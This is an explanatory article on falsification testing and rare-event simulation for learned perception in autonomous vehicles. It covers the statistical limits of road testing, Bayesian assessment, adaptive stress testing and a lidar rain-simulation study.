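# Falsification testing and rare-event simulation for learned perception

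## What it means to test perception by looking for its failures

Falsification testing searches for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how often such failures would happen in use when they are too rare to count directly. Researchers apply both to learned perception software. This software, usually a neural network trained on examples, turns camera, radar or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, their tracks and predictions of where they will go next. Most of the published work concerns self-driving cars, which depend on such software.

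A detector can find 99% of pedestrians and still miss a certain kind of pedestrian every time in a certain kind of light. Testers who look for failures try to identify these cases and estimate how often a car will encounter them.

### The chain from sensor to brake

A car approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross a dark street away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors record the scene several times a second. In each recording, or frame, a neural network called a detector marks the pedestrian with a box and a label. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame as the same person and estimates her speed and heading. A predictor uses that history to forecast her position over the next few seconds. If the forecast puts her in the car's path, a planner applies the brakes.

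According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 carried a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software detected and classified objects, tracked them, calculated their heading and velocity, and kept revising the car's planned motion to avoid conflicts.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) uses two equations to describe how perception errors affect driving. The list of objects that reaches the planner is the true scene plus an error, *W* + *E*. The car's response is its driving policy applied to that list, *R* = *DP*(*W* + *E*). The plus sign doesn't mean literal addition, but the notation separates the perception error from the car's response, which people often conflate. Standard perception tests measure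 *E*, but safety depends on *R*, which a large error may leave unchanged and a small one may ruin.

### Why average accuracy can hide a dangerous miss

Developers usually grade a detector on a fixed set of labelled scenes. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and mean average precision also accounts for false alarms. Neither metric distinguishes a harmless miss from a dangerous one. For example, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall by the same amount as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*).

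Kaul and colleagues rescored three perception pipelines on two public driving datasets by the braking or steering that each error would require. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the chosen thresholds for a critical error. Rescoring could also change how the pipelines ranked. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 tracks against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more needless braking in total. However, the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes, and roughly 90% of the missed cars that passed it and scored as critical on that dataset were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find candidate failures, not to certify safety.

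An average score hides failures more easily when the cases involved are rare. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 are pushing bicycles at night. Missing all 20 lowers a detector's recall by only 0.2 percentage points, which could go unnoticed in a comparison of two software versions.

### Single misses and runs of misses

A miss that looks dangerous may have no effect if it lasts only one frame. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many misses would cause a crash in a simple case, where a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h with a lidar detector running at ten frames per second. The tracker dropped an object only after the detector had missed it nine times in a row. After the tracker dropped the stopped vehicle, the car had to go at least 0.48 seconds without braking, or about five more frames, before it could no longer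 stop in time, so a crash required at least 14 misses.

The detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of individual frames. If those misses were independent, 14 or more of them in the 55 frames of the longest approach would be very unlikely. Salay and colleagues, after raising the miss rate to allow for sampling error, put the chance in ordinary scenes at no more than about 1 in 87,000. But they warn that misses are not independent for unusual cars, which the detector will probably keep missing after the first miss. In the extreme case, where every miss came from a car that the detector could never find, the per-frame miss rate would be the same, but the chance of that many misses in one approach would be about 5%, thousands of times higher than if misses were independent.

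Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the perception software of Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, with a model that deleted objects at random, and simulated the car following another vehicle to a red light. Detecting that vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered far more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a crash even at a low detection rate.

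How long a gap can safely last depends on the rest of the car and on the traffic. Fourteen frames in the stopped-vehicle case come to 1.4 seconds. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), by contrast, 27.3% of simulated highway runs in which the lead vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) notes that missing a lead vehicle may have no consequence if it is faster than the car behind. Kaul and colleagues found a pipeline that missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but both vehicles were slowing to a stop, and the braking required never rose above a moderate 2.4 metres per second squared.

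A car can also respond unsafely when it detects a pedestrian in every frame. In another of Piazzoni and colleagues' simulations, the car detected a jaywalking pedestrian in each frame, but the tracker kept losing the link between detections. After each loss, it treated her as a new object with no history, and so no velocity. As the chance of a loss approached one half, the software could no longer predict her path, and the car did not brake.

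The simulation was designed to reproduce the failures behind the Tempe crash, in which Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with a bicycle. Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reported that the radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The sensors had registered her in time, but the software then changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane.

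### The terms of a failure search

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides terms for this kind of testing. (A cyber-physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, is one in which software and physical machinery interact over time.) The system under test is whatever the tester is trying to make fail, which may be the detector alone, the whole perception chain, or the vehicle. A disturbance is anything the tester varies, such as rain, sensor noise, the pedestrian's position or another driver's behaviour. Because driving unfolds over time, the tester usually has to choose a disturbance for each time step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

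The base distribution gives the assumed probability of each sequence in real use. Testers build it from recorded data or expert judgement, and any errors in it carry over into every later estimate of how likely a failure is.

A failure is a violation of a stated requirement, which has to be precise enough for a computer to check. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For the pedestrian, the requirement might be that the moving car never touches her, or only that the detector never loses her for more than half a second. These requirements pick out different failures, since the car may stop in time even if the detector loses her for longer, or hit her even if it doesn't. The tester also has to choose what counts as a miss. Kaul and colleagues matched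 a detection to an object only if the two centres were within 2 metres of each other, so a box 2.1 metres off counted as a miss, although a real planner might have handled that error.

### Three tasks and the decisions they inform

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance *x* that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing *x* with the highest probability *p*(*x*) under the base distribution. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of every failing *x*. This total is *P*(fail) = E[1{*x* fails}], where *x* is drawn from the base distribution and the indicator 1{*x* fails} equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not.

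The answers can be quite different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car from the earlier example fails to stop for a crossing pedestrian only in the following circumstances.

| Failing scenario | Chance per crossing |
|---|---|
| She carries a large mirror through thick fog | 1 in 10 million |
| She pushes a bicycle across an unlit stretch of road | 1 in 20,000 |
| She steps out from behind a parked van in heavy rain (30 variants, differing in her speed and the van's position) | 1 in 100,000 for each variant |

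Falsification might return the mirror case. That would refute any claim that the car always stops and give engineers a failure to reproduce and fix, but it would be a poor guide to what they should work on over the next month. Most-likely failure analysis would return the bicycle case. A company could use that result to decide what to fix first, or it could keep its cars off unlit roads until it had a fix.

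The failure probability is the sum of all the entries, about 1 in 2,900 crossings. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road needs this kind of figure to compare with the risk it is prepared to accept. The van scenarios form a failure mode, a group of failures with a common cause. Each is less likely than the bicycle scenario, but together they account for roughly six-sevenths of the risk, so a company that fixed only the bicycle failure, the most likely one, would leave most of the risk in place.

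When failures are this rare, counting them in randomly chosen scenarios takes a great many runs. Importance sampling is one way to reduce that number. It simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then corrects for the oversampling.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. One counterexample shows that the system can fail, at least in the simulator. If the search finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. How sure anyone can be of a system's safety when no failure has been found is an open problem, according to the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the survey.

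### Black-box testing and white-box verification

Testers can attempt all three tasks while treating the system as a black box, feeding in disturbances and recording the outputs. In one aviation study that the Stanford AI Lab describes, testers had no access to the simulator's state and controlled only the seed of its random number generator, but they still found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

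White-box verification uses a model's internals to try to prove that no permitted input can break the requirement. A successful proof is better than testing because it covers inputs that nobody thought to try. A verifier might start with one image and consider every version whose pixels differ from the original by less than some small amount. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could produce. If the ranges at the last layer exclude a wrong answer, the requirement holds for the entire set of images.

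Often the ranges are too wide to give an answer, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, which makes two cases. A network with *n* such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Good verifiers avoid examining most of them, but this growth is still the main reason the method has worked on small networks and been hard to apply to large ones. Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) generally too large for it.

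Verification tools have improved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest where each problem has a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can process convolutional networks and transformers, two designs common in computer vision, but Kaulen and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

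Apart from size, verification is difficult because it requires a mathematical statement of the property, and nobody knows how to write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Salay and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because such tasks are hard to specify. A proof that small changes to one photograph do not change the answer is useful, but it does not cover images of other pedestrians, or the tracker and planner downstream.

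Black-box testing works even when the network is too large to verify formally, and it can check a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as "do not hit the pedestrian", without defining a pedestrian in pixels. However, it provides evidence about the scenarios tried rather than a proof, and that evidence is only as good as the simulator and base distribution used to generate them.

Some people propose that if nobody can explain how a weapon that finds its targets with learned perception works, its test record should stand in for the explanation. This proposal is only as strong as the tests' ability to reveal rare failures.

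## Why passed tests say little about rare failures

A clean test record is good evidence against a serious rare failure only if a system with such a failure would probably have failed at least one of the tests. There are five objections to assuming that it would, based on the rarity of failures, the difference between tests and real use, the impossibility of listing every way to fail, changes to the software, and the definition of failure. Engineers studying software for uses such as flight control had worked out much of this argument by the early 1990s.

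### Rarity

If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability per trial is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5%, which gives *pn* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. For example, a thousand trials without a failure give a bound of about 3 in 1,000.

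The 95% means that if the failure probability were above the bound, the system would pass every test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one trial, a self-driving car would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock got the same number in their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, from the exact formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a death.

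This figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles. Even cars twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed when some deaths occur. Their time estimates assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
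|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate 20% below the human rate (even chance of detecting the difference) | 5 billion | 225 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of its true value, if that is the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | about 500 years |
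| Death rate 5% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting the difference) | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The required mileage grows so quickly because a small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 11 billion miles, we would expect about 124 deaths at the human rate and 99 at a rate 20% lower, and chance alone can easily move either total by ten. Over 275 million miles, the expected totals are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart.

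Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously when Kalra and Paddock wrote, though robotaxi fleets have since driven far more. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe before its release, and called for supplementing it with other methods, including simulation. They also noted that the benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, changes over time, and had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

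One reply is to count events more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that comparing crash rates would take only about a million miles, and that seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from becoming deaths, whoever was driving. Kalra and Paddock give similar figures of 1.6 million miles without a reported crash and 3.9 million without a reported injury.

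But we can estimate deaths from crash counts only if crashes are fatal as often when software drives as when people do. A car with a learned detector might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that distracted drivers cause, and still not brake at all for the occasional pedestrian the detector misses. Elaine Herzberg was on foot when she was killed, so she had no seat belt or air bag to protect her.

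Counting serious injuries as well as deaths may not reduce the required test mileage much. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) estimates that New York's yellow taxis drove 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone. That is one per 134 million miles, so an autonomous vehicle would need about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

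### Earlier results for aircraft software

Aviation sets far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

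Developers can also forecast reliability from the trend of improvement as they fix bugs, but the forecast may show that reaching the target would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would take longer to appear than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

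They also considered faster testing, which can help if the system rarely has to act. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month could complete the necessary tests in 16 days, but a system that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight controller does, would need the full million years. A lidar detector running at ten frames per second would also need that long if every frame counts as a separate input.

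Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a failure-free record implies about the future for someone who starts with no relevant knowledge. If the software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. For a 95% chance, the forecast can extend only one nineteenth as far as the record, so 275 million miles without failure would support a forecast of about 14 million more.

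Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, to readers who had taken this as a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

### How prior evidence reduces the testing needed

Before putting a car on the road, engineers run simulations and check parts of the design, so they already know something about its safety. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results.

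A full prior is hard to justify, and the result depends heavily on it when the tests produce no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing one. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

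For a clean record, the worst case has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its engineering goal of ε deaths per mile, or its death rate is barely above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* clean miles, the odds that the car meets its goal are

posterior odds = prior odds × e^(*n*(*p* − ε)).

Here *p* is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε is a hundredth of that. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence already has odds of 9 to 1, so the tests only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the tests have to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million clean miles.

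In the favourable case, the 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so the safety case depends mainly on how the assessor arrived at the 90% prior.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a good record with earlier products gives little support for confidence in a new one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But success here means a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and by the rule of three, it would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show that just one of the earlier cars had achieved it. The earlier cars must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

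Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source for a strong prior, a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. In the arrangement Koopman and Wagner describe, learned software drives, and a separate monitor without machine learning shuts it down if it leaves a safe envelope. They report success with a monitor that stopped an unmanned military vehicle from speeding. The approach is harder to apply to perception. A monitor can read a car's speed from its wheels, but it can't stop the car from hitting pedestrians without detecting them. If it relies on the learned detector, it will miss the same people. An independent check, such as braking for any solid object in the lidar data, could justify a strong prior, but only for the hazards it can detect.

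The advantage also disappears if people die during testing. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues found that the conservative method required 78.9 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that the car was 20% safer than human drivers, while a standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior required 6.4 billion. The conservative method must allow for the possibility that any car meeting its goal would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever produce 43 deaths, so the deaths count very heavily against the claim.

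### Representativeness

The rule of three applies to real driving only if the test miles are a random sample of it. If a detector fails only on unlit roads, which make up 10% of real driving but 1% of the test miles, failures will be ten times as common in real driving as in testing. In that case, 275 million test miles without a failure would be no stronger evidence than 27.5 million representative miles without one.

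The miles also have to be independent. Ten thousand trips past the same bus stop are not ten thousand independent tests of whether a car can detect pedestrians, because the background hardly changes. A detector that misses an unusual object once will probably miss it again, as Salay and colleagues warned about consecutive frames.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a piece of software's reliability always depends on the environment it is used in. The same operating system, for example, fails much more often at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, and so no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

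Testers can respond by writing down a base distribution and either drawing their tests from it or weighting the results to match it. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this for highway traffic in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They trained software drivers to imitate people in US government recordings, and used a range of these imitators to represent normal driving. They acknowledge that the resulting failure probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate the base distribution. The recordings show how people drive around each other, which may differ from how they drive around a driverless car.

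The base distribution is hardest to estimate for the conditions that matter most. If the recordings contain only two pedestrians pushing bicycles along unlit roads, the true frequency of such encounters could easily be several times higher or lower than in the recordings, and the estimated risk from them would be wrong by the same factor. Estimation is even harder in war, because an enemy can choose the conditions.

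Simulation allows far more tests but doesn't make them more representative. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence depended more on whether testers could trust the simulated environment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct.

### Coverage

A test plan based on a list of scenarios will mostly find failures that its writers thought of. This matters less in other kinds of engineering, where one hard test can replace many easier ones. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software usually lacks this continuity. It tends to fail on particular combinations of events, which testers can't find by increasing a single stress until something breaks. A detector that finds a pedestrian in heavy rain could therefore miss her in drizzle if the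 sun is low and her coat is grey.

With learned software, it's also hard to know which cases are missing. Koopman and Wagner note that nobody writes a full specification for such a system, so its training data serve as the requirements. Engineers can't easily tell whether those data are complete, and they can't rely on their own sense of which cases are alike. The slides reproduce pictures of a car and a bus that networks stopped recognising after slight changes to the pixels.

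Random sampling from real use is the best reply to this objection, since it doesn't require a list of possible failures. Every kind of failure, including those nobody has imagined, appears in a random sample about as often as it occurs in use. But the sample has to be enormous, because most serious failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

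Testers can find failures sooner by looking for them directly. Koopman and Wagner recommend feeding a system corrupted sensor data, impossible numbers and clocks that run backwards, and report that this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing had missed. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because finding some kinds of failure doesn't show whether others remain.

Missing a failure mode also distorts any estimate of the total risk. In the earlier example of the crossing pedestrian, a search that found only the bicycle scenario would put the failure probability at 1 in 20,000, when the true figure was about 1 in 2,900. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that the usual statistical checks can miss this kind of error. In a simple case with two separate failure regions, the estimate from a sampling method aimed at only one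 region converges to the probability of that region alone, and with high probability its measured error looks acceptable. A narrow error range is therefore no evidence that the search has found every important failure mode.

### Software change

Road testing takes years, and developers may update a car's software many times before it ends. Strictly speaking, each version is a new system with no test record. Even a repair can make things worse, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse. They wrote that engineers would apparently have to run the software for a long time without any failure arising from a fix to be confident that the fix had introduced no new fault. This concern is greater when engineers retrain a neural network, because retraining can change millions of parameters at once and so affect how the network responds to scenes unrelated to the original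 problem.

The old miles still deserve some credit, though, because most new versions closely resemble the ones they replace. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the human benchmark under the favourable prior described above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

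If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met the engineering goal, whereas the belief about the new version is weaker. The old version's miles don't reduce the remaining 20% doubt, which is about the effects of the update.

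The value of past testing therefore depends on an argument that the update did no harm. Re-running old tests supports this argument only for the situations they contain. A company can also limit the harm if the argument is wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on staged deployment, in which a company starts with little exposure and expands as safe operation justifies more confidence. This limits the early risk, but the public is still exposed to it.

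### Definition of failure

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether this is correct driving depends on how much danger it creates for others and what exceptions the rules allow. They concluded that it was infeasible to define correct driving well enough to verify it.

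A poor pass criterion can make a dangerous system look safe. In a simulation by Piazzoni and colleagues, a car detected a jaywalker in every frame but did not brake. It would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only missed detections.

Companies testing on public roads have often reported disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements as a measure of safety. The rate may fall because the software has improved, or because drivers have come to trust the car too much and no longer intervene when they should. If regulators reward a low rate, companies have a reason to reduce disengagements whether or not the car becomes safer.

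Test records can also omit how a system failed. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned motion or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous, but a log may record only that it failed. Four failures in 50,000 decisions could then mean four unnecessary stops or four missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

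It is hard to decide whether an intervention was a failure. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation, and the result depends on how they model other road users.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring danger on a scale. O'Kelly and colleagues recorded the shortest time to collision in each simulated drive, so a near miss counted as worse than an uneventful trip. This removes the need to assign blame. Testers still have to choose the threshold for danger, and the same time to collision may matter more with a cyclist than with a truck.

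### What a search for failures would have to deliver

To answer the objection from rarity, a failure-seeking method would have to find serious failures in far fewer runs than random testing needs. It would also have to estimate how often those failures occur and how far off that estimate could be.

The estimate would need a base distribution that matches the conditions of use, including the rare ones. If the runs are simulated, it would also need evidence that the real system fails where the simulated one does and doesn't fail where the simulated one is safe.

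Testers would have to put an upper limit on the probability of the failures they had not found. To handle software updates, they would need either a search practical enough to repeat for every release or a tested rule for deciding which old results still apply. They would also have to state in advance what counts as a failure, tie that definition to actual harm, and check how much the results change under other reasonable definitions.

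## Experiments that search for conditions that defeat perception

Searching for failures saves runs only if the tester can use each run to choose the next one. Search programs therefore score every run, including the ones that pass.

### How a search works

The tester first decides which disturbances can vary and within what limits. For the pedestrian crossing the dark street, these might be her starting position, her walking speed and the rainfall. The program picks a value for each, runs the system in a simulator and scores how close the run came to a failure. It then picks new values based on the scores so far, and stops when it finds a failure or has done the allowed number of runs.

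A useful score separates a near miss from a comfortable pass. Suppose the car must never come within one metre of the pedestrian. The program can score a run by taking the closest distance between them and subtracting one metre. A run scores 5 if the car stops six metres short and 0.5 if it passes her at 1.5 metres, and a negative score is a failure. Engineers call this number the robustness of the run, and the program tries to lower it.

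Robustness can be misleading when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. An engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute can hide the effect of a road speed in tens of kilometres per hour, and the program may then keep working on the wrong quantity. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ForeSee that avoids this problem by working on one part of the requirement at a time.

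Programs also differ in how they use the scores. Optimization treats a whole scenario as a list of numbers. It may change the numbers slightly and keep the changes that lower the robustness, or fit a statistical model to past runs and use it to pick the most promising scenario to try next. Tree search builds a scenario one time step at a time, so it can keep the opening seconds of a promising run and try different continuations. Reinforcement learning also works step by step, but it trains a policy, a rule that picks each disturbance based on the current situation. Step-by-step methods have an advantage when a failure builds up over time, as when a tracker loses a pedestrian after several missed frames.

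### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas a search for any failure may return one as improbable as the pedestrian with the mirror in thick fog. Ritchie Lee and others introduced the method in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account.

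At each time step the program chooses a disturbance *x* and receives a reward.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | log *p*(*x*) |
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus, which may be zero |
| The run ends without a failure | A large penalty |

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the disturbance under the base distribution, given the situation at that moment. The program tries to maximize the total over the run. For a run that ends in a failure after *T* disturbances, the total is

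log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*_T) + bonus = log[*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*_T)] + bonus.

The product in brackets is the probability of the whole sequence, provided that each disturbance depends only on the current situation. Every failure receives the same bonus, and the logarithm of a larger number is larger, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one.

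The penalty has to be big enough that a likely but safe run can't outscore an unlikely failure. In the earlier invented example, the bicycle failure had a probability of 1 in 20,000 (natural logarithm −9.9) and the mirror failure had a probability of 1 in 10 million (−16.1). An uneventful crossing with a probability of one half has a logarithm of −0.7. With no bonus and a penalty of 1,000, the bicycle failure correctly ranks first, followed by the mirror failure and then the uneventful crossing. With a penalty of only 5, the uneventful crossing would score −5.7 and rank first.

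For the aircraft problem, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) makes the penalty infinite, which guarantees the right order but doesn't show the program which safe runs came close to failure. Lee and colleagues instead subtract the miss distance, the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the run, and say that a suitable measure of this kind can greatly speed up the search. Neither version rewards severity, so once the program has found a failure, it spends the rest of its budget looking for a more probable one, even if that one does less harm.

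Lee and colleagues maximize the reward with Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a disturbance, and each path from the root is the start of a run. The program favors branches that have led to high rewards and branches it has seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the explored tree, it completes the run with random disturbances, then uses the total reward to update its estimate of the reward from each branch along the path.

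The ACAS X prototype came as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search program could choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, as in the aviation study that the Stanford AI Lab describes. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so the search program could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They had drawn the starting positions from a distribution likely to produce conflicts, so 18% is not an estimate of the risk to air traffic. In several of these failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted to their first instruction. One aircraft then climbed towards the other from below.

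Other failures were less realistic. In some, the pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction and then obeyed it, which pilots don't normally do. The base distribution allowed this because it modelled pilots as flying as they had intended during the reaction delay, whatever the instruction.

The method has two other limits. Tree search converges on the best sequence if it has unlimited runs, but with a finite number it returns the most likely failure it has found, which may not be the most likely one overall. The likelihoods it reports are also useful only for ranking failures. One of the aircraft failures had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is a probability density and doesn't measure how often such an encounter would occur, which has to be estimated with different methods.

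### Simulated rain on recorded drives

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) adapted the aircraft study's method to search for errors in a car's estimates about the vehicles around it, rather than for a physical event. The experiments added simulated rain to the lidar data from 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The rain model removed some points, shifted the measured distance of others, and added false points where a laser pulse would have reflected off a drop.

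The altered data went through a chain of three programs. A neural network called PointPillars detected the vehicles, AB3DMOT linked the detections into tracks, and a second network, CoverNet, predicted where each vehicle would go. Tracking failed if the chain lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position. Prediction failed if CoverNet's five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

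The study compared tree search with random sampling from the same rain model, using the same number of iterations for each, up to 2,000 per scene. It also ran an attack that uses the detector's internals to find and remove the lidar points the detector relies on most.

| Method | Disturbance | Scenes with a failure | Average time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Rain at 20 to 40 mm per hour | 51.2% | 90 minutes |
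| Random sampling | Rain at 20 to 40 mm per hour | 25.1% | 60 minutes |
| Tree search | Rain at 5 to 15 mm per hour | 31.7% | 90 minutes |
| Random sampling | Rain at 5 to 15 mm per hour | 22.1% | 60 minutes |
| Attack on the detector | Removal of chosen lidar points | 69.1% | 200 minutes |

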